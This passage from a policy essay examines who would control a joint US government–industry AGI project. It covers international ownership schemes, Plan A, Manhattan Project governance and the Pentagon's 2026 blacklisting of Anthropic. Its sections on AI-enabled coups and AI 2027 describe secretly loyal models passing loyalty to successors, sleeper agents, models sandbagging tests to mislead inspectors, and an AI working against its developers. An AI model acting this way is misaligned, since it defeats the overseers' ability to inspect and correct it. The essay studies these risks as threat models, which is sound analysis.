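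Forethought's other answer is that allies have economic leverage. American labs depend on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, which gives these allies a stronger position than any ally had when Intelsat began. Allies might withhold these supplies or threaten to sell them to China, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". The author admits that such threats are currently far-fetched, but expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is close and they could lose everything. The United States would also gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips by agreeing to share control, and would give up little.

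That might persuade the United States to join, but it gives the country much less reason to stay. As Forethought acknowledges, the dependence could end once the United States has a domestic chip industry or enough chips to build AGI. An AGI might then help it replace the rest of what its allies supply. Britain had the same problem, since its scientists and uranium were most valuable to the Americans before they had a bomb. In its work on Intelsat, Forethought lists as an open question whether anyone can enforce commitments once one member has a decisive advantage.

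### Open Global Investment

In 2025, Bostrom proposed another way to share control, which he calls Open Global Investment. One or more private companies, probably American, would develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere in the world could buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

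In Bostrom's illustration, shareholders would have one vote for each class A share, 10 for each class B share and 1,000 for each class C share. Anyone could buy class A shares, but class B and C shares might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and some class C shares might go to the founders. Investors from any one foreign country might be able to own up to 20 percent of the company. The company would hold the model weights, and it could put some of its data centers abroad to make seizure harder. The company and the host government would each have something like a veto over a dangerous model, since the company could decline to build it and the government could forbid it.

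Bostrom compares this with three better-known models:

- Manhattan Project: a national project would need enormous public funding and would give foreigners no ownership. It would also put AGI in the hands of the security services, with no separate company that could refuse.
- CERN: an international laboratory like the one that runs the Large Hadron Collider could be fairer to other countries. But it would be slow to set up, and it would be hard to keep secrets among staff from all over the world.
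- Intelsat: a consortium of governments would be closest to his model, because its members would invest and expect a return. It would still need a treaty and a lot of government money.

He prefers a company mainly because it would save time. Negotiating a treaty could take years, while stock markets, company law and property rights already exist, and the leading labs are already companies. He also thinks that rich and powerful shareholders would defend the company against seizure. He intends the model only for the period before superintelligence. He concedes that an Intelsat-style project might look more legitimate to other governments. Such a project would also let those governments avoid American taxes on their share of the profits.

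The fairness argument is more complicated. Bostrom compares the models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, and 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. These figures are a better guide to who would profit than to who would decide. In his example, 1,000 class C shares would have as many votes as a million class A shares, so a few founders could still control a company with owners all over the world.

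One reader objected that foreign governments wouldn't believe any American guarantee after Trump. Bostrom replied that international investors still buy American assets and that interest rates on long-term US government bonds aren't very high by historical standards, so people apparently still trust American property law. That is a reasonable reply about ordinary companies, but it's weaker evidence about a company whose product could decide a war, because the US government would be much more tempted to seize such a company than to default on a bond.

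OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share sales would be a step toward what Bostrom proposes. But if the White House keeps choosing who can use new models, a foreign pension fund might soon own part of a lab whose best model its country isn't allowed to use. Bostrom anticipated such restrictions and thinks rivals would still have somewhat less reason to race if they shared in the profits.

### Plan A

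*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes having many labs in many countries instead of a joint project. Its "Plan A" would make it very hard for any lab to get far ahead of the others. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The authors think the governments could find about 98.5 percent of those existing chips. Nearly all chips would go to data centers that both countries could inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train the models there, but only up to a capability limit, which both countries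 would raise at the same time.

Companies would have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters. Dozens of companies could then catch up with the leaders. Model weights would stay unpublished in the monitored data centers, and the deal would ban new advanced open-weight models. In the mid-2030s the countries would pause development at AIs about as capable as the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment until superintelligence arrived in 2040.

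Under the deal proposed in *Introducing Plan A*, no international body would hold the AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the paper, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the deal would eventually include every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. But the paper describes the countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would get access to the AIs and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

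Plan A would have two host countries so that no single host dominates. Each could destroy the other's AI data centers if the other broke the deal, but would have to expect the same in return. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, the countries would also destroy the data centers they had built since signing it, so that a new race wouldn't start with far more computing power than the old one.

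The plan is much vaguer about how the two countries would settle ordinary disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, points to a passage in which a Chinese company discovers a way for AIs to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China gives in. In general, the plan bans a practice everywhere when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", thinks it is unsafe. The critic argues that governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling each dispute by force, so they would hesitate to let a rival hold their economies hostage if the agreement had no procedure for resolving disputes.

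A reply on behalf of the authors said that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better one. It argued that public research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present race even without a better structure. That may be true, but the critic also doubts that the threat would be stable. Radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree for months about whether a training run was dangerous. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might even gain by destroying everyone's data centers, and the other side would know this before signing.

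Both governments would also gain power over their own citizens. People would rely on AI for nearly everything, and most of that use would run on computers that officials could monitor. The plan allows some private use without stored records, but the critic says that it guarantees privacy for only a very small share of computing power and has no mechanism to make governments respect that privacy. The reply was that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI, and that the plan could still work with much more private use. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

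## Who would have the final say

A joint AGI project could divide power or merge it, depending on who could stop whom. If company leaders and officials could refuse each other's orders, each side would check the other. If the two sides acted together and nobody outside could stop them, the project would merge powers that are now mostly separate. It could also do both, if the two sides restrained each other but nobody outside the project could restrain them.

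### Six decisions

One person might decide when to train a new model while someone else decides what it may do. Six decisions matter most:

- Starting a training run: a large run takes up much of the project's compute for months and may produce a model more dangerous than any before it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board of technical experts legal authority over this.
- Using the strongest model: someone has to choose who can give it instructions, and for what purposes, often before any outsider has tested it.
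- Writing the model spec: whoever writes it chooses whose instructions the AI should follow when the project's director, the president and the law disagree.
- Allocating compute: chips that are busy with military work can't also test a new model for safety, and a person with a large share of the chips can run far more copies than anyone else.
- Releasing a model: until a release, only insiders have the new capability.
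- Classifying information: officials who make a discovery secret also limit who is able to object to it.

No American joint project exists, so these answers are inferences from how contractors, joint ventures and agencies usually work:

| Decision | Defense contractor | Joint venture | Government agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a training run | The company, though officials choose what to pay for | The venture's board | The agency's director, under the president |
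| Using the strongest model | The company for its own work, officials within the terms of their license | Managers, under rules the board sets | The director, though the president can demand access |
| Writing the model spec | The company, within the contract | The board, perhaps with the consent of both sides | The director, within the law |
| Allocating compute | The company, unless the president uses the Defense Production Act | The board for the venture's own chips, each partner for the rest | The director, within the budget Congress approves |
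| Releasing a model | The company, within the contract and export controls | The board, within export controls | The director or the White House |
| Classifying information | Officials | Officials | Officials |

Officials would control classification whatever form the project took. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority can decide that information should be secret. They can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it, which leaves out much of a private lab's own research. A joint project would bring that research within their reach. An official losing an argument on a joint venture's board might then object that the company's best technical adviser lacked the clearance to take part.

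Owning a model gives a company little control over its release. According to Fortune (2026), export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks this summer, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Both companies owned their models outright. In October, Conner listed basic questions still open about the administration's unpublished framework, including who had access to it and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

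A joint venture is the only one of these forms in which officials and company leaders would have to agree, so a lot depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose a board of five officials and five executives splits evenly over whether to keep using a model that researchers suspect of deceiving them. The five who want to continue win if the model stays in use until a majority votes to stop it, but lose if its use is suspended until a majority approves it. The founding agreement would need to set a default for each decision, and these defaults might matter more than the number of seats each side has.

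The contractor model divides power most clearly. Officials can withhold money or block a release, and the company can turn down the work, though it sees far more of the daily work than they do. If the project were a government agency, former lab executives would be employees or advisers. Everyone would ultimately answer to the president, so any real check would have to come from Congress or the courts.

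### Who decided in the Manhattan Project

Supporters of a joint project cite the Manhattan Project more than any other precedent. At a meeting on October 9, 1941, President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to begin production without presidential permission.

A Top Policy Group was responsible for broad policy. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* lists its members as Bush, his deputy James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the army chief of staff, General George Marshall. Roosevelt approved the work in January 1942 with a handwritten note advising Bush to "keep this in your own safe".

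An overlapping group directed the technical work. Smyth (1945) writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, that a reorganization put the projects "in the hands of a small group" of seven: Bush, Conant, and five scientists and engineers.

This arrangement ran into trouble when the army took over construction in 1942, because nobody had a way to settle disputes between the army and the scientists. For example, the scientists wanted to buy a production site in Tennessee immediately, but the colonel in charge put it off for further study. On September 17 the army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. Within two days, Groves acted to obtain the site.

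Groves worked under a new Military Policy Committee, which had one member each from the army, the navy and Bush's office. Stimson had wanted seven or nine members, but Groves preferred three because he could keep three people well informed. A committee that is kept informed this way also depends heavily on the person who informs it. On November 12, 1942, the committee followed the recommendations of Groves and Conant, canceled one method of making bomb material, and sent the other three to full-scale production without pilot plants. The scientists' committee approved the main decisions two days later.

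Roosevelt decided on money, allies and postwar policy, while Groves and his committee made most of the engineering choices. In December, Bush's *Present Status and Future Program* (1942), addressed to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall, asked that the president seek at least $315 million from Congress, give clear instructions about sharing information with the British, and eventually set postwar policy. Roosevelt approved the production program on December 28.

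Scientists influenced those choices mainly by persuading Groves. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the weapon, but he didn't decide how much uranium to produce. In July 1943 he warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as expected. The physicist Ernest Lawrence then lobbied for more of his uranium-separating machines, and Groves "let Lawrence talk him into" doubling the plant (Department of Energy, 2010).

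Companies had similar influence. DuPont's managers resisted taking on plutonium production and told Groves that mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was unlikely. DuPont also supplied three of the four members of a committee Groves appointed to review the whole program. Another contractor, Tennessee Eastman, chose the layout of part of the uranium plant it would run. But Groves set the deadlines, which stunned the contractors, who missed them by months, and no company could veto the purpose of the work.

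Even with this short chain of command, Arthur Compton, who led the reactor research, began building the first experimental reactor under a stadium in Chicago without telling Groves or the scientists' committee. When they found out, some feared a runaway chain reaction in a crowded city, and Groves and a group of scientists needed several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small. The reactor worked safely on December 2, 1942. Having the final say matters little if the people doing the work can take a dangerous step before anyone with authority hears about it. An AI developer could take such a step by starting to use a new model internally.

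### What Congress knew

Congress had almost no part in these decisions. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) explained in a memo that the Manhattan Project's money came from appropriations for the Army Corps of Engineers and from a fund for speeding up production. Stimson had spoken to the Speaker and other House leaders, and officials had described the project "in a general way" in secret sessions with a House subcommittee. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress authorized $800 million for the project in 1944 through an innocuous clause, and only eight of its 531 members knew what the money was for. That was more than a third of what the project spent by the end of the war.

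Harry Truman came across the Manhattan Project as a senator and dropped his inquiry when Stimson asked him to. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018), officials had to brief him on it after he succeeded Roosevelt. Aschenbrenner's point that even the vice president didn't know is therefore true of Truman but not of Wallace, who helped set policy.

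The Manhattan Project kept information from Congress more effectively than it prevented leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports more than 1,500 leak investigations. It also traces some practices of later secret programs to the project, including hidden budgets and telling Congress as little as possible.

The Department of Energy calls the Manhattan Project's secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. He knew the money would come as long as the White House supported him. This probably helped him finish in time. But the leaders of an AGI project might be able to use AGI against their own citizens, so citizens should worry about those leaders having the same freedom from ordinary politics.

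### The change in 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1, 1946 moved control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members needed Senate confirmation. The act also required the commission to keep a new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses of Congress, informed. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* credits Senator Brien McMahon, the bill's principal author, with a key role in the transition.

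Scientists had campaigned for civilian control after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left them freer to speak. According to the Nuclear Museum, they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945. Enrico Fermi, who had led the first reactor experiment, said that scientists were not refusing to work for the government but were unable to.

They got much of what they wanted. The 1946 act put a new commission in charge of both the military and the peaceful development of nuclear technology and gave Congress a regular way to supervise it, but it didn't make the work public. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, last-minute changes to the bill thwarted some of their hopes for openness, partly by adding heavy punishments for distributing nuclear secrets.

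The reform came more than three and a half years after Roosevelt approved the factories and almost a year after the United States had used the bomb. An AGI project on the same timetable would get its civilian overseers after the most important decisions had been made, and perhaps after its leaders had become strong enough to ignore the overseers. The scientists' campaign also influenced the government because it still needed them. If AI systems did the research, the leaders of an AGI project would have much less reason to listen to their scientists.

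### Where the comparison fails

Civilian control of the bomb's development didn't divide the power to use it, and today the American president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. She notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. She sees a similar problem with the chief executives of the AI companies, who individually make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people.

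She objects that the harm arises differently. A president who orders a launch could kill millions within half an hour, whereas the harm from a chief executive's release of a model comes later, when other people use it to write malware, spread false information or develop biological weapons. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful, improvable capability to the public. If she is right, copying the Manhattan Project's chain of command would give officials good control over a launch decision, which AI doesn't involve, but poor control over what happens after a release.

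The objection is weaker for a model that the project never releases, since a few people would control it, as a few people controlled the first bombs. But the project's staff might use an unreleased model all day for research, planning and security, whereas a bomb sits in storage until someone uses it. Officials would have to supervise a constant stream of small uses, too many for one person to approve individually.

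The economic historian Tooze (2026) raises a different, financial objection. In *Against historic normalization*, he argues that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" drive today's dangerous technologies. He repeats a colleague's observation that canceling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

A project's source of funding affects who has the final say. Leslie Groves, who directed the publicly funded Manhattan Project, needed only the support of the White House. The leaders of a contractor or joint venture that relied on private investment would also have to satisfy shareholders and lenders, who could make a pause extremely expensive even without board seats. A publicly funded agency would avoid only some of this pressure, because a decision to stop AGI development could still wipe out much of the value of the companies that supply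 it.

### How control could narrow further

More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project. Most didn't know its purpose, but the scientists who did could argue, delay or quit. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could free leaders from depending on other people in this way, and describe three ways it could happen.

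The most direct way for one leader to gain control is to replace staff with AI systems that obey that leader. In one illustration, a lab builds an AI to do the work of its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for stricter ethical limits, but managers reply that these would hurt productivity. The AI will then carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal, which could include preparing the way for a coup. The same thing could happen in a government department or, most dangerously, in the armed forces.

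The project could lead to a coup that nobody planned at the start. Leaders have legitimate authority, so an AI that usually obeys them is doing its job. It is harder to decide in advance what the AI should do when the law is unclear, or when a president and a court disagree about it. Davidson told Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that would-be autocrats now have to offer justifications their supporters can accept, because they need those people's help. They wouldn't have to persuade an obedient AI workforce.

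Secret loyalties are harder to detect. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with AI systems could tell those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model would build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on until the models were running inside the government. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably have noticed, but there may be few colleagues left once AI systems do that work.

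Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Inspectors might still detect such goals, and Forethought concedes that detection methods will improve too. But inspectors may have weaker AI than the project, or too little access to its training data. In a joint project, the officials might be inspecting a company's models with that company's own tools.

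The remaining danger is exclusive access. Lab employees can currently use powerful models with few safety limits, and the public gets a more restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, projects will have good reasons to let fewer people use them. A chief executive might claim an exemption from limits on access to work faster, and a president might claim one for national security. Once research is automated, researchers would no longer need access either. Better security is among the strongest arguments for a joint project, but it could also leave a handful of people as the only users of the project's best AI.

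These mechanisms reinforce each other. A person with exclusive access could ask the AI how to hide a model's secret loyalty from inspectors, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the risk is significantly higher with a single project than with several, though still serious with several. All three mechanisms require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. The argument explains how a coup could happen but doesn't establish how likely one is.

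### Project Prometheus

Forethought shows the mechanisms working together in a short story set in 2030. The US government puts frontier AI development and compute under one authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr. Nathan Reeves to run it with very broad powers. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

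Reeves comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his technology. On the advice of an AI that only he can use, he has every new system built to be secretly loyal to him. The military's tests don't detect this, because no other organization has AI as capable. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

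This scenario is hypothetical and leaves out much of what would probably go wrong for Reeves, such as a researcher who complains to Congress before losing her job. It's still useful because Reeves starts with lawful authority and a motive he could sincerely think was good. Replacing the White House's appointee with a lab executive, or the reverse, wouldn't have helped.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

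In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a much longer story about a joint project headed by a committee. They call it a forecast and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. It is still a scenario, though, and they say they don't endorse many of the choices in it.

In the story, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that the leading American lab, OpenBrain, suspects its best AI of working against it. The government expands its contract with the company and sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest. The committee then has to decide whether to keep using the suspect AI, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

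The story branches here. In one version the lab races on, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, a decision that two switched votes would have reversed. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept this partly because they get places in the project.

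The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Its members know that they could take over the world if the AIs obeyed them, and some are tempted. They agree on several rules:

- Any change to the model spec needs the approval of every member.
- The spec tells AIs not to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
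- All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the records of everyone's conversations with the models.

The 2028 election is the first big test of these rules. The AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but committee members support different candidates, and none of them can get its advice in secret. The committee agrees to give both major parties equal access, partly from idealism and partly because any member could tell the press if it didn't. When the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. Most voters accept this, although they know very little about the committee.

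In a short summary of *AI 2027*, the committee mostly acts for the common good and releases the AI to the public, and people quickly grow richer. But in the full scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this good outcome partly to luck and to "virtuous people winning power struggles". They think that a group with so much power could not stay out of democratic politics forever, and that the committee would eventually have to give up its control of the AI or use it to end democracy.

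### Whether officials and executives would check each other

The best argument for a joint project is that its two sides would watch each other. Neither can easily dismiss the other's leaders, and they want different things, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who oppose centralization unless it is needed to reduce other risks, agree that powerful people could keep each other in check. They argue that even the most powerful leaders should want strong protections against a coup while it is still unclear who would benefit from one.

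*AI 2027* plausibly describes a committee in which some members would like to seize power but fear that their allies would lose their nerve or betray them. The members have equal access to the records, which makes a plot harder to hide, and changes to the spec must be unanimous, so one honest member can block them.

A committee of ten officials and ten company executives may be less balanced than it looks. A president can dismiss most senior officials in the executive branch, so all ten officials may vote as the president wants. The president would then need only one executive for a majority, and that executive's company might well depend on federal contracts or permits. Requiring unanimity prevents this, but in *AI 2027* the unanimity rule applies only to the spec, and the vote to slow down needed only a simple majority.

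A unanimity rule also favors whatever is already in the spec. Before the merger in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's spec is vague but seems to put company leaders at the top of the chain of command. If the company had kept that wording when the committee adopted the unanimity rule, any executive on the committee could have blocked a change. Officials joining a real project would need to settle the spec before agreeing to give each member a veto.

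Each side can also check the other only if it understands what the other is doing. In *AI 2027*, the early committee has to judge technical evidence about a suspect AI while the company's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a "compromise" that lets the company continue at nearly full speed. Reading the records of a superhuman AI's conversations would be harder still, so members would rely on AI assistants to do it. If those assistants were secretly loyal to one member, that member would control what the others read.

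Members also have to believe that the others will resist. Davidson told Filan how coup leaders succeed with only a minority of the army behind them. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he said that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a plotter mainly has to convince each of them that the rest have already accepted the coup. One tactic is to gather the senior generals, announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody speaks up, each general takes the others' silence as consent. The same thing could happen in a committee of 10 or 20 people, especially if one of them had a superhuman adviser to help choose the moment.

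Human employees also act as a check. In *AI 2027*, the committee exists because of a whistleblower, and the chief executive keeps his job because employees protest. A project that had handed its research to AI would have few people left to blow the whistle or protest. Committee oversight therefore looks most reliable early in a project and weaker as the AI improves, unless outsiders can see enough of the project to take over the missing employees' role.

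The check fails if the two sides agree. Officials and executives might both prefer to keep the best AI to themselves, for security, for profit or because they are reluctant to give up power. Each could then help hide what the other was doing, and rules that let them monitor each other would not protect anyone else. Kokotajlo and colleagues think Congress could regain significant influence if the committee split, because the AIs would then not all be working for one side. They think Congress couldn't do much against a united committee with AIs throughout the government, industry and the military.

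## What power the government gains over the labs

Officials can put pressure on a lab without a joint project. During 2026 they threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, cut it off from military work, and imposed a license requirement that took two of its best models offline. They also asked frontier labs to show the government new models early. These episodes are the best evidence so far of what officials could do to company leaders who shared a project with them.

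### Anthropic's two limits

Before the dispute, the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the company's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military were looser than the commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's approval.

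These limits were terms in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change a model or switch it off once the military had installed it.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new internal platform and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, Dario Amodei argued about those two by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

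Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic thought that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" and that existing law didn't address the change. Anthropic is well placed to judge how reliable its own product is. It has no special authority to decide that a law is out of date, but it can decline a sale without that authority.

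Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the law should be the only limit on the military's use of AI. In January he ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language. When he met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon.

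Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and the Pentagon's affiliates. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

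Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely.

### The blacklisting

On February 27, Trump posted that he would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how the military fights, and told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help.

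About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the supply chain label and barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

Agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the State Department canceled its Anthropic work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use the model. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being linked to it. The company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

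Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether it could have forced Anthropic to sell on his terms. Negotiations continued after he formally declared the company a risk on March 3. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Anthropic challenged his use of the older law, which covers the Pentagon's sensitive systems, before Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed cases in both courts on March 9.

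Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't fully inspect.

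That left "trust", which the Pentagon said it had lost partly because Anthropic had become hostile in the press. Lin ruled that officials had punished the company for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the law didn't allow Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. She wrote that the government's claim of national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

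The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on April 8, when it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

On September 25 the court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, worried that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting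 of Anthropic* (2026).

The two courts disagree about whether officials retaliated, but their rulings can largely both be in force. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those its contractors run for it. Lin struck down the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The government was expected to appeal her ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

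The Pentagon didn't change course after Lin's ruling. A week later, Michael reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). By September 11, the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

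On October 13 Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition. CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

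Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the panel majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The full D.C. Circuit hadn't acted on the rehearing request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

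### Overruling a vendor or punishing one

The government's defenders begin with accountability, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he says it can't become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

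Two incidents give this argument some force. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits, and an officer shouldn't have to do that in the middle of an operation.

But the health agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The phone call would have been about exceptions to limits that the Pentagon had already worked under for two years.

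Katsas's worry about models shutting down is about behavior trained into the weights. The two limits were contract terms, which couldn't make Claude refuse anything. The Pentagon tests each model for unwanted behavior before installing it, and an installed model doesn't change by itself, although tests can miss things. Signing the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have removed the danger either. The government told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance whatever the contract said. The military has this problem with any developer whose models it can't fully inspect.

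The accountability argument supports letting the Pentagon buy its AI elsewhere. Lin agreed that it could, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But the argument gives no reason why a company that sells boots to the army shouldn't use Claude for its payroll.

The government's later interest in a more powerful Anthropic model is also evidence that it did not really fear sabotage by the company. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it.

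The Pentagon was entitled to replace Anthropic, but the wider measures look like punishment. It is harder to tell whether officials were punishing the company for its public criticism or for its refusal. Hegseth made his threat on February 24 and tied it to the contract, so he may just have been bargaining hard. Lin points out that the private emails had been respectful and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The distinction matters a great deal in a free speech case, but it would matter less to a lab leader considering joining a project with the same officials, because objecting hurt the company either way.

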